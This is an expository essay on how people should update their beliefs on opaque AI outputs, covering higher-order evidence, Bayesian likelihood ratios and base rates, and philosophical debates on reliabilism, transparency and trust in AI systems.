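# How to update on AI outputs that cannot be checked: higher-order evidence and deference to opaque sources

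## First-order evidence, higher-order evidence and opaque sources

People often get answers from AI systems that they cannot check. In the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at photographs of faces and reported how strongly they believed that each person was over 21 when the picture was taken. An on-screen "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their first estimate. They could see the face but not how the system reached its recommendation. The "DGP" of the title is the data-generating process, the mechanism behind the recommendations, which the experimenters expected people to treat as unknown. How far should a participant's belief move in response to the recommendation?

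That question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. For machine-learning systems it is called the reconciliation problem, which *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes as uncertainty about how users should reconcile their own judgements with outputs whose reasoning they do not understand. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An opaque source is one whose evidence or reasoning the user cannot inspect or follow, and an unauditable output is an answer the user cannot check. The problem is then how a user should adjust their credence in response to an unauditable output from a reliable but opaque source.

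### The pilot and the red wall

First-order evidence bears directly on a question, as the lines in a face bear on someone's age. Higher-order evidence is about what one's evidence supports, or how well someone has judged it. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting connects this distinction with two kinds of mistake, those people make because their information is incomplete and those they make because of what they do with the information they have.

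The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of the standard example, in which a pilot, Aisha, is flying a small unpressurised aeroplane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99, but she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, which is in fact what the readings support. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get them right only half the time.

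The readings are first-order evidence about the fuel. The altitude is higher-order evidence: it makes no difference to how much fuel is in the tank, but a great deal of difference to whether Aisha should trust her sums. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, an early source of the case, holds that the pilot should become much less confident, even if she is lucky, suffers no ill effects and has calculated flawlessly. (Philosophers dispute this, and some think that her belief about the fuel should stay with the gauges.)

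The philosopher Richard Feldman pointed out that the pilot's situation differs from a more familiar kind of bad news, which epistemologists call an undercutting defeater. A defeater is any information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You have learnt nothing that suggests another colour, but the wall's appearance no longer gives you good reason to think it is red. You can still see that looking red is, in general, a good reason to think a thing red, and that you responded sensibly to the evidence you had. If Aisha takes the altitude seriously, however, she has to doubt whether the readings ever supported "enough fuel" and whether she handled them competently.

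Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, thinks Feldman's contrast is partly right but puts the difference in the wrong place. For example, someone might suspect Jocko of a murder because a witness saw a yellow Hummer in the victim's street and Jocko drives one, then learn that Jocko's car was repossessed a month before the crime. This is ordinary undercutting, yet it leaves no general link between yellow Hummers and Jocko's guilt. On Christensen's account, higher-order evidence is different because it forces a person to "bracket" some of her reasons, setting them aside even though they may be perfectly good, because she cannot trust herself to weigh them. After ordinary undercutting, she can still give all her evidence its full weight, but it no longer supports the same conclusion.

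Two consequences follow, and both apply to AI outputs. First, higher-order evidence is relative to the person. A colleague on the ground who has the same charts and also knows Aisha's altitude can still trust his own calculation, whereas the red lamp matters to anyone who looks at the wall. Second, higher-order evidence casts doubt on a person's answer whichever answer they reached. Thin air would have cast the same doubt on Aisha's calculation if she had concluded that she was short of fuel. By contrast, learning about the lamp undermines the belief that the wall is red but not the belief that it is not red, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Joshua DiPaolo.

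### The two roles of an output

Altitude is an unusually clean example of higher-order evidence because it has no bearing on the fuel. Another reasoner's answer can be first-order and higher-order evidence at once. In Christensen's example, a man and his friend split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20% tip. Both do the sum in their heads, and when they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. He gets $43 each and she gets $45. Her answer is partly first-order evidence that the share is $45. But because they worked from the same bill, the disagreement also shows that at least one of them made a mistake, and their records give him no reason to assume it was her. He ends up roughly as confident in her figure as in his own.

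An opaque output has the same two roles. If a system that is usually right displays "More likely Over 21" for a picture, the output is evidence that the person is over 21, because the system displays it more often for people who are over 21 than for people who are not. It also indicates that evidence for the claim exists in the picture or in the data behind the system, whether or not the user noticed any. If the user had already decided that the person was under 21, the output is a sign that she may have misread the face. If she had formed no view, she has no judgement to question and learns only that there is probably evidence to be found.

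Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that evidence is normally both first-order and higher-order. Suppose there are wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office. It is hard to be sure whether they strongly support the claim that he carves wood there, since he might have walked them in on his boots. Write C for "Roger carves wood in his office" and S for "the shavings strongly support C". Learning S should make you more confident of C, so P(C | S) > P(C). Probabilistic relevance is symmetrical, so P(S | C) > P(S). Learning that Roger carves wood in his office should therefore make you more confident that the shavings were strong evidence. The general argument assumes that people should usually be unsure exactly how far their evidence supports a claim, and that claims are more likely to be true when the evidence supports them. Both assumptions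 seem hard to deny when a user is looking at a face or an X-ray.

Hedden and Dorst conclude that it makes little sense to sort pieces of evidence into first-order and higher-order ones. One can instead sort the paths by which a piece of evidence bears on a claim. A path is higher-order if it runs through a proposition about how strongly one's evidence supports the claim, and first-order if it does not. This suits AI outputs well, and it guards against the mistake of counting one output twice. Talk of two roles invites a user to move her credence once because the system is usually right and then again because the output shows that evidence exists.

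The term "higher-order evidence" is ambiguous in another way. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes evidence about whether a way of responding to one's evidence is reliable from evidence about whether it is rational. A student who believes a textbook that, unknown to her, is full of fabrications is rational but unreliable. Someone would be reliable but irrational if they believed every prediction in an email from an apparent crackpot who can in fact see the future. A track record is evidence of reliability, and it may be all that the user of an opaque system has, because she cannot inspect the system's reasoning and judge whether it was good.

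### Access, skill and time

Later writers start from a definition of opacity from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, every "epistemically relevant" element of the process. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

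Opacity in this sense varies with the person and the moment. It is less clear what counts as a relevant element, as Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist may well know something about each of them, such as its outcome. If we divide it into single additions, we can doubt that every addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation may turn out not to be opaque. Beisbart discusses a repair by Durán and Formanek, who refer to the steps of a *justification* that the agent can neither access nor survey. He takes this to mean that a process is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. He finds the repair too narrow for simulations, because a person can also fail to understand why an outcome arose. But a user deciding whether to believe an answer mainly needs to check it, and she may be unable to do so for three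 different reasons.

She may have no access to the evidence. A system can draw on records that are closed to her or on training data she will never see.

She may have the evidence in front of her and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque to users who lack the capacities to interrogate them from systems that are opaque in principle, to developers as much as to users. Søgaard argues in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that size alone is enough to prevent even experts who inspect a network from explaining why a given input led to a given output. He starts with a model that anyone can read and makes it bigger. A person can trace an answer through a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, but nobody can follow a tree with millions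 of nested conditions, even though it works on the same principle. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine their behaviour.

A person may also lack the time to survey the steps behind an output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, characterises opacity as an inability to survey the steps in time for whoever has to decide. He adds that, at present, neither engineers nor ordinary users can survey a language model's steps in real time.

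An institution can remedy secrecy by opening its records, and a user who lacks the right training can consult someone who has it, but extra time helps only if a person could follow the steps. When she has to decide, all three obstacles leave her in the same position, with an output and whatever she knows about its source. Anyone who relies on a human specialist is in much the same position. In the discussion under his essay, Schliesser agrees that language models are opaque in the same way as human experts, which is a reason to expect the philosophy of expertise to apply to machines as well. One commenter resisted the parallel with human institutions on the grounds that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy decided as it did, while as far as anyone knows no auditor could do this for a language model.

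### What "right 90% of the time" means for belief

Users often know little more about an opaque source than a percentage. Reliability is the percentage of a source's answers that are right within a given class of questions, and it has no definite meaning unless that class is specified. Calibration is how closely a source's stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. A source can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A system that is right on nine questions in ten but attaches "99% certain" to every answer is fairly reliable but poorly calibrated. A system that answers "50%" to every question in an evenly balanced set is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a user tell which claims are true.

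Neither figure fixes how far a credence should move. For that the user needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule is

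$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

or, in words, new odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

The running example uses invented numbers. A user faces a yes/no question from a large set in which "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. An opaque system is right on 90% of the questions in the set, and the user, working alone, is right on 80%. Each one's accuracy is the same whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", so the system answers "yes" to 90% of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and "no" to 90% of those whose correct answer is "no". These figures do not specify whether the user and the system tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

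Suppose the system returns "yes" before the user has thought about the question. Her starting odds are 1 to 1. The system is nine times as likely to return "yes" if that answer is correct as if it is not (0.9 divided by 0.1), so her new odds are 9 to 1 and her credence rises from 50% to 90%. Her own unaided "yes" would have had a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2) and raised her credence to 80%. Her credence equals the source's reliability in both cases only because her starting odds were even, so the match does not show that one should always believe a source as strongly as it is reliable.

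But that match depends on the even base rate. If the same system, with the same error rates, answers questions on which "yes" is correct only one time in ten, the user starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A "yes" multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 9 to 9, a credence of 50%. Out of 1,000 such questions, "yes" is correct for 100, and the system returns "yes" for 90 of them. It also wrongly returns "yes" for 90 of the other 900, so half of its 180 "yes" outputs are mistaken. The system still answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly, because it gets 810 of the "no" questions right, and a "no" from it is now correct almost 99% of the time. From a starting credence of 1%, a "yes" would take the user only to about 8%.

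A program can be 90% reliable even when its outputs are worthless as evidence. On the lopsided set, a program that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but its likelihood ratio would be 1 because it would give the same output whatever the truth was. To update on an output, the user therefore needs to know not only the program's accuracy but also how its errors divide between the two answers and what her credence was before she saw the output.

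The arithmetic assumes that the user may rely on the 90% figure and that she has no reasons of her own to consider alongside the output. Philosophers disagree about what she should do in both respects. Computational reliabilism, the subject of *Beyond transparency* (2025), holds that a system's reliability can justify belief in its output even if nobody can see how the system produced it. Its opponents reply that the user also needs some grasp of why the answer should be true. If she has reasons of her own, the total evidence view holds that she should weigh them together with the output, while preemption holds that an authority's verdict replaces them. If she has already reached the opposite answer, some philosophers think she should defer to the more reliable source even when her own reasoning was sound. Others think she may keep her belief if her first-order evidence does support it.

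## Whether a reliable but opaque system can justify belief

The user in the running example raised her confidence from 50% to 90% because she accepted that the system gets 90% of the questions right. Suppose that figure is correct and she knows nothing about how the system works. The dispute is whether she is justified in believing its answer or still lacks something, such as a person who is accountable for the system. Here, a belief is justified when someone has formed it in a proper way rather than by a lucky guess.

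### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends the view that reliability is enough to justify belief. He starts from process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she has no idea how eyes work. Applying the theory to algorithms in *Beyond transparency*, Durán argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. This describes its tendency over a suitable range of cases, not just its record so far.

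Durán argues that justification does not require transparency, which would mean that someone shows the path through the algorithm that led to the output and that the user has reasons to think the algorithm really followed it. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers and that singled out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would point to the system's graph of links between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows how baricitinib could hinder the virus from entering cells. Durán thinks the user can look for justification outside the system, without examining its algorithm, as people do with a microscope. They rely on a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, trained observers know what to look for, and other scientists can accept or reject what those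 observers report.

He calls such things reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance: how developers chose and prepared the data, how the system scores on tests, how it handles errors, and whether similar methods have worked before. If a system predicts the course of a disease, for example, researchers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients. Indicators can also count against a system. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses. A hospital could have discovered much of the evidence against it without reading the code. Its makers had tested the software too little, the error messages were cryptic, the operators had not learnt what the messages meant, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose if the software failed.

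Other indicators concern scientific practice, such as whether subject experts helped build the system and whether it uses concepts and theories the field accepts. Durán also counts what a scientific community does with the outputs. After the baricitinib proposal, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences and might harm immunodeficient patients. The researchers who had proposed the drug accepted this limit, and later laboratory tests supported its use. Doctors could learn from the published exchange which patients the recommendation suited, even if they knew nothing about the graph.

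Sometimes a community finds that an accurate output doesn't mean what it seemed to mean. Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care these patients received. Physicians assumed that it compared patients who received the same care. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean "safe to send home" would have drawn a false conclusion.

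Different people have different parts of this higher-order evidence. Developers know which data they used and which tests the system failed, and physicians see whether its diagnoses prove correct as their patients get better or worse. A patient has almost none of this evidence at first hand and depends on people who have it.

Durán thinks a system needs more than a high score to be reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which some 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 for the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random face from the "criminal" group above a random face from the other group. To check that it had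 not merely memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán takes the original score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, although the score does not strictly measure that. He still counts the network as unreliable, because its categories have no connection with research on criminal psychology, law or the social causes of crime.

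This example mixes two complaints. Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. If he is right, users should give its labels less weight, and nobody in this debate need disagree. He also complains that the labels would lack justification however accurate they were, which is an odd claim for a reliabilist to make. If the network really were right about 95% of people in each group, its label would be evidence, although weaker than that figure suggests. Where one person in a hundred has a conviction, a "criminal" label would raise a user's credence from 1% to about 16%. She might have excellent reasons not to act on it, including the presumption of innocence. But the missing theory mainly gives her a reason to doubt that the pattern exists outside the photographs.

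Base rates also raise a problem for Durán's definition. On the lopsided questions, where "yes" is rarely correct, the system in the running example is still right 90% of the time, so on his definition the user is justified in believing every "yes", although half of them are false. A reliabilist can reply that the relevant process is the narrower one of answering "yes" to questions of this sort, which is right only half the time. This seems to be the best reply available, but a reliabilist who gives it concedes that the overall percentage never justified the belief.

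A system can also be reliable without the user having any evidence that it is. Someone who receives a first email from Dorst's clairvoyant crackpot, and knows nothing about the sender, should hardly change her mind. The definition requires only that the algorithm be reliable, so she can't use it to decide how much to revise her belief. The indicators can help because she can find out about them.

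### The transparency regress

Durán, in *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos* ("Towards an epistemology of algorithms"), outlines two further objections to transparency, which he calls regress and bootstrapping. The regress arises because people rarely make a large neural network transparent by reading it. They use another algorithm. One such tool, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour around a single case and lists the features that counted for and against the prediction. If the network predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against. One can set out the argument like this:

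1. A user is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if she has an explanation of how the algorithm reached it.
2. When the algorithm is opaque, that explanation is itself the output of another algorithm.
3. So she is justified in believing the explanation only if she has an explanation of how the other algorithm reached it, and so on without end.

A defender of transparency could reject the second step and insist on an explanation simple enough for a person to check by hand. But a user can understand a simple model without knowing whether it matches the network. Koskinen (2023) points out in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that while the original system stays opaque, nobody can guarantee that an after-the-fact model shows how it really reached its conclusion. The user would have to rely on tests of the explaining tool, and therefore on the tool's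 reliability. If she may rely on the tool's reliability, it is hard to see why she may not rely on the network's.

Reliabilists also face a chain of justification, since a test score is only as good as the answer key and the testers' care in marking. In an earlier paper, Durán and Nico Formanek accept that whatever is used to establish a system's reliability must itself be reliable. An externalist, who thinks that justification can depend on facts outside the believer's view, can say that the chain is sound as long as each link is in fact reliable. A user deciding what to believe needs something she can find out, but she can often stop at an outcome that someone can check. For example, a birth certificate can show whether the person in the photograph was over 21. So the regress counts against anyone who makes explanation a condition of all justified belief in outputs, but it does not show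 that explanations are useless as further evidence.

Bootstrapping is the mistake of using a source to show that the source itself is reliable, like checking a fuel gauge by reading it again. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán accuses Wu and Zhang of a similar circularity, saying that they justify the network's outputs by the same inner functions that produced them. The charge seems unfair when applied to their accuracy score, since the labels on the photographs came from outside the network. It is fairer when applied to the network's inner workings, because even someone who knew for certain that the network relied on the distance between the eyes would not know whether that distance has anything to do with crime.

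### Dependence with nobody to trust

Koskinen herself objects that reliability is the wrong thing to look for, or at least not the only thing. Modern research is collective, and no member of a large team can check everything the others contribute. Members often lack the training to check it even if they had the time. Koskinen describes a widely held view among philosophers who study scientific communities, which she calls the necessary trust view, that scientists can manage this dependence only by trusting one another.

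Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in holding that trust in this sense is more than reliance, because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. A scientist trusts her colleagues to be honest and careful, to follow accepted procedures, and to make acceptable choices when a decision involves values, such as which kind of error would be worse. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can be trusted in this way. Scientific communities keep this trust from being blind through training, peer review, and records that let others examine the work later.

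Instruments fit into this picture because the scientists who use them can trust the people responsible for them. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts its designers, who do understand it. But Koskinen argues that nobody, not even a developer, can take full, informed responsibility for an AI system that is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, so the scientists who depend on it have nobody to trust.

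Her example is a small, garish patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. If someone prints the patch and puts it almost anywhere in a scene, image classifiers will label a picture of that scene "toaster". The reason is not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice if her classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible.

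Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her AI system could together count as one agent, with the human taking responsibility for the whole. Palermos and Pritchard allow for such extended agents but require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong inside the process, which a user of an opaque classifier often can't do. Andy Clark drops the requirement, because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science treats the two kinds of opacity differently. A researcher's claim needs a public justification, and this need not retrace the thoughts that led her to it. A mathematician may arrive at a theorem by a hunch that she can't explain, but she still has to publish a proof. When a claim comes from an opaque network, there may be no separate justification to publish. (Where there is one, because scientists use the network only to suggest hypotheses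 and then test them by other means, Koskinen agrees that opacity does no harm.)

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They are responding to scholars who argue that highly accurate AI systems deserve the status of experts, which would oblige people to rely on their predictions. Ferrario and his co-authors hold that a human who has successfully made a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Kim, in *Can AI become an Expert?*, treats trust, explainability and responsibility as components of expert status and asks whether society should grant that status to a highly opaque system.

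These are reasons not to call an AI system an expert, and perhaps to deny that anyone has a duty to obey it, but they are weaker reasons not to believe its outputs. Aisha the pilot would be foolish to ignore her fuel gauge because it doesn't understand fuel. Understanding would matter to her credence if sources that have it make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are easier to foresee. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim about reliability.

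### Trust in the people who tested it

*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. This neural network predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and scientists rely on it even though its inner workings are opaque. The paper argues that they are entitled to do so if empirical tests have firmly established the system's reliability for the context in question and trustworthy researchers carried out those tests properly. Scientists don't have to trust AlphaFold2 itself, or find a person who understands everything it learnt in training.

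Like Koskinen's view, the reply relies on accountable people, but they answer for the tests rather than the mechanism. The question is then whether a person can take responsibility for a system she has tested thoroughly but does not understand. It seems she can, at least when she can compare its outputs with something independent. Laboratories can check AlphaFold2's predictions, for example, by determining protein structures experimentally. No one can check a forecast about events several decades away until long after it is made, and a system that classifies people as "healthy" may build in a choice of values that no measurement could confirm. AlphaFold2 shows that trust in someone who understands the system is not always necessary, but it leaves open whether such trust is necessary in these cases.

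A further reply is that scientists don't fully understand anything else they use either. Koskinen grants that researchers can't be aware of all the background assumptions in their own work. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes even though, as Duede (2022) recounts in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, the optics of their day could not account for refraction. If trust required someone who knew every relevant element, those astronomers should not have trusted their telescopes. Koskinen can answer that scientists have learnt how people typically go wrong and have developed ways to catch these mistakes. But she also considers whether verification, robustness tests and similar methods might come to do the same for AI. The difference between trusting people and trusting AI would then be one of degree, and it would shrink as people learnt how AI systems fail.

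Ross (2022) points out in *AI and the expert* that most people can't follow the reasoning of a structural engineer or an epidemiologist. A doctor who wanted to make a diagnosis fully transparent to a patient would have to put the patient through something like medical school. Yet laypeople reasonably defer to experts, even on whether to leave their homes ahead of a hurricane. Ross argues that people call for transparency in AI mainly because they want to know whether a system deserves their trust. If they can establish that in another way, using an opaque system may be acceptable. She doesn't think it always is, because a hiring program could combine facts such as postcode and university in a way that amounts to selecting by race.

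A patient may be unable to follow her doctor's reasoning, but other doctors can follow it and object when it is bad. On Koskinen's account, nobody can do this for an essentially opaque system such as a neural network. The patient, however, cannot follow the reasoning in either case. She benefits from other doctors because they make it more likely that someone has caught the mistakes, and careful testing of a machine can provide some of the same benefit.

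### Instrument, expert or testifier

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and wants to know what justifies them. He denies that a good test score is enough, partly because developers can often train many networks that score equally well but behave very differently in use. He then asks whether the reasons for relying on instruments or experts would supply the missing justification.

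Duede thinks some instruments work by physical causes. When radiation enters the tube of a Geiger counter, it frees an electron from the gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade registers as a charge. Under the right conditions this has to happen, whether or not the user knows any physics. Other instruments rely on theory. A computer simulation carries out a procedure that mathematicians have justified, and a person could in principle do the same calculations by hand. Duede thinks a neural network works in neither way. No direct causal link between its subject matter and its output guarantees the result, and although anyone can write down the function it computes, nobody knows what principles that function follows or when they apply.

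Duede argues that the comparison with experts also fails, because experts have reasons that others can examine. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't judge the proof, but she knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. Duede accepts this higher-order evidence only because it points to first-order evidence, the proof, which somebody has evaluated. Even if a network has something like reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. He concludes that reliance on deep learning belongs to a new category, in which scientists run experiments on their models much as they do on the natural world.

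A chain of higher-order evidence probably doesn't have to end in reasons that someone has examined, and could instead end in a long run of correct predictions. But Duede's contrast between networks and physical instruments still matters to a user, because the same number of successful tests supports a broader conclusion about a thermometer than about a classifier. Mercury expands in a regular way, so someone who has tested a thermometer at several temperatures can be confident about those in between. A classifier that has passed thousands of tests can still label a scene a toaster because someone has stuck a patch on the wall.

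The argument over categories continued in 2026, when Boisseau attacked the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was never meant to show that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, treats AI systems as measuring instruments that learn. They make inferences that scientists used to make, which blurs the line between instruments and agents, but she does not credit them with agency in any strong sense.

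A related dispute is whether an AI output is testimony, the kind of evidence we get when someone tells us something. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. One response is to revise the definition or invent new concepts for machines. Bell prefers to keep the definition and model AI systems as testifiers, reasoning about them as if they were people who tell us things, without claiming that they are. He reads some of Ross's later work on deference to opaque systems this way.

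The modelling approach has the advantage that a user can drop the comparison with a human speaker where it misleads her. When a stranger gives her directions, she may worry that he is mistaken or lying. She can worry that a machine's output is false without any theory of its mind, but worrying that it is lying assumes that it intends to deceive. If she doubts that the system has intentions, she can ask instead whether anything about the way its developers built it would make it return "yes" when the answer is "no".

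### Which of these disputes should change a credence

If two users both start at 50% and give a "yes" from the system a likelihood ratio of 9, both should move to 90% when they see one, even if one regards the output as testimony from a kind of expert and the other as a reading from an instrument. The same holds if they disagree about whether the system understands the question, or about whether justification can depend on facts that the believer can't see. These disagreements concern what to call the belief or whether it counts as justified, and they give neither user a reason to think "yes" is more or less likely to be correct.

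Several of the arguments above bear instead on whether the nine-to-one ratio is right. Suppose the user doubts the people who reported the 90% figure. She gives a 70% chance that they tested the system properly and the figure is right, and a 30% chance that the figure is worthless and the system does no better than a coin toss. She should then expect the system to be right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 of the time, so a "yes" should make her only 78% confident, slightly less than the 80% she would reach by working out the answer herself. If an independent group repeats the tests and her confidence in the figure rises to 95%, the same "yes" should make her 88% confident.

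Durán's indicators and Koskinen's accountable people both affect this calculation. A published validation study, a developer who knows the subject, and testers who would lose their reputations over a false figure all make the 90% more believable. Duede's point that networks can do equally well in testing but give different answers in use makes it less believable for new kinds of question. A user can take all this into account without deciding who is right about justification.

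However, a credence alone cannot meet Koskinen's demand for public justification. A scientist might be 90% confident in an output and still have nothing to publish that her colleagues could examine. If the output turns out to be wrong, the people it harmed will want to know who was responsible, and they cannot learn that from a likelihood ratio.

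## Weighing the output with one's own evidence

Users of opaque systems usually have some evidence of their own. Participants in the age experiment could see the face, and a doctor who receives an automated diagnosis has normally examined the patient. According to the total evidence view, users should keep this evidence and add the output to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defends this view for AI and calls the output a contributory reason, one that counts for or against a claim alongside the user's other reasons.

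Lange takes the view from philosophers who write about human authorities, among them Dougherty, Jäger, Lackey and Dormandy. They accept that an expert's word should weigh heavily and may outweigh everything else a layperson knows. But they deny that the layperson's other reasons stop counting once the expert has spoken. According to preemption, those reasons do stop counting, because a person who mixes her own judgement with that of a more reliable source will make more mistakes.

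### Two answers to one question

In the running example, the system is right on 90% of the questions and the user on 80%. Suppose she works out her own answer before she sees the output. Suppose also that she and the system err independently: whichever answer is correct, she is right 80% of the time on the questions the system gets right and 80% of the time on those it gets wrong. (If they tend to fail on the same questions, their agreement is worth less.)

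As before, a "yes" from the system takes her from even odds to 9 to 1. Because the errors are independent, her own "yes" still has a likelihood ratio of 4 after she has taken the output into account. She can therefore multiply again:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{36}{1}$$

Odds of 36 to 1 are a credence of 36/37, or about 97%. If her own answer was "no", it counts against "yes" by the same factor, since she answers "no" to 20% of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and to 80% of the others:

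$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{9}{4}$$

That is a credence of 9/13, or about 69%, that the system's "yes" is correct. Counting cases gives the same results. Out of 1,000 questions, the answers fall like this:

| Correct answer | Both "yes" | System "yes", user "no" | System "no", user "yes" | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (500) | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
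| "No" (500) | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |

When the system and the user both say "yes", they are right 360 times out of 370. When the system says "yes" and the user says "no", the system is right 90 times out of 130.

A user who ignored her own answers and gave every output a credence of 90% would be right on average, because the system gets 900 of the 1,000 questions right. But she would not notice that the system is right on 720 of the 740 questions where its answer matches hers and on only 180 of the 260 where it differs. If she could get a second opinion on only some of the answers, she would not know which ones to choose.

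With these figures, weighing never changes which answer she favours, because the system's answer stays ahead even when she disagrees with it. Weighing can change which answer she favours if her own evidence is stronger than usual. Suppose one face leaves her 95% sure that the answer is "no", and she is right 95% of the time when she is that sure. Her evidence now has a ratio of 19 against "yes", so the odds for "yes", the system's answer, are 9 to 19, and her credence in it should be only 32%. Doubts about the system can have a similar effect. The user who gave a 30% chance that the 90% figure was worthless expected the system to be right 78% of the time. If she disagrees with it, her credence in its answer should be about 47%, slightly less than her credence in her own.

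Unlike updating on the output alone, this calculation requires the user to know how often she errs and whether her errors tend to coincide with the system's. Her own error rates may be the hardest to find out, since few people record how often their judgements are right. If she believes she is right 80% of the time and the true figure is 60%, she will assign the system's answer a probability of 69% after a disagreement when she should assign it 86%. She must also settle on her answer before she sees the output, because an answer influenced by the output is not independent of it.

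### Evidence that there is evidence

A user who has no error rates can't do this calculation. She may know only that a system she considers reliable found support for a claim, as when a research tool reports that medical studies favour some treatment. In 2007 Richard Feldman proposed a principle for such cases, "evidence of evidence is evidence". More exactly, evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, quote his example of two detectives working on the same crime. One has evidence that Lefty did it, and the other has evidence that Righty did. If each learns that the other has equally good evidence against the other suspect, both should suspend judgement, even if neither has seen the other's file.

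Evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim itself. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, imagines that someone draws a card from a standard pack. John knows which card it is, and you know only that it is black. Learning that it is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. It therefore also doubles the chance that John knows it to be the ace of spades, which would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because two of the 26 black cards are aces, just as four of all 52 cards are.

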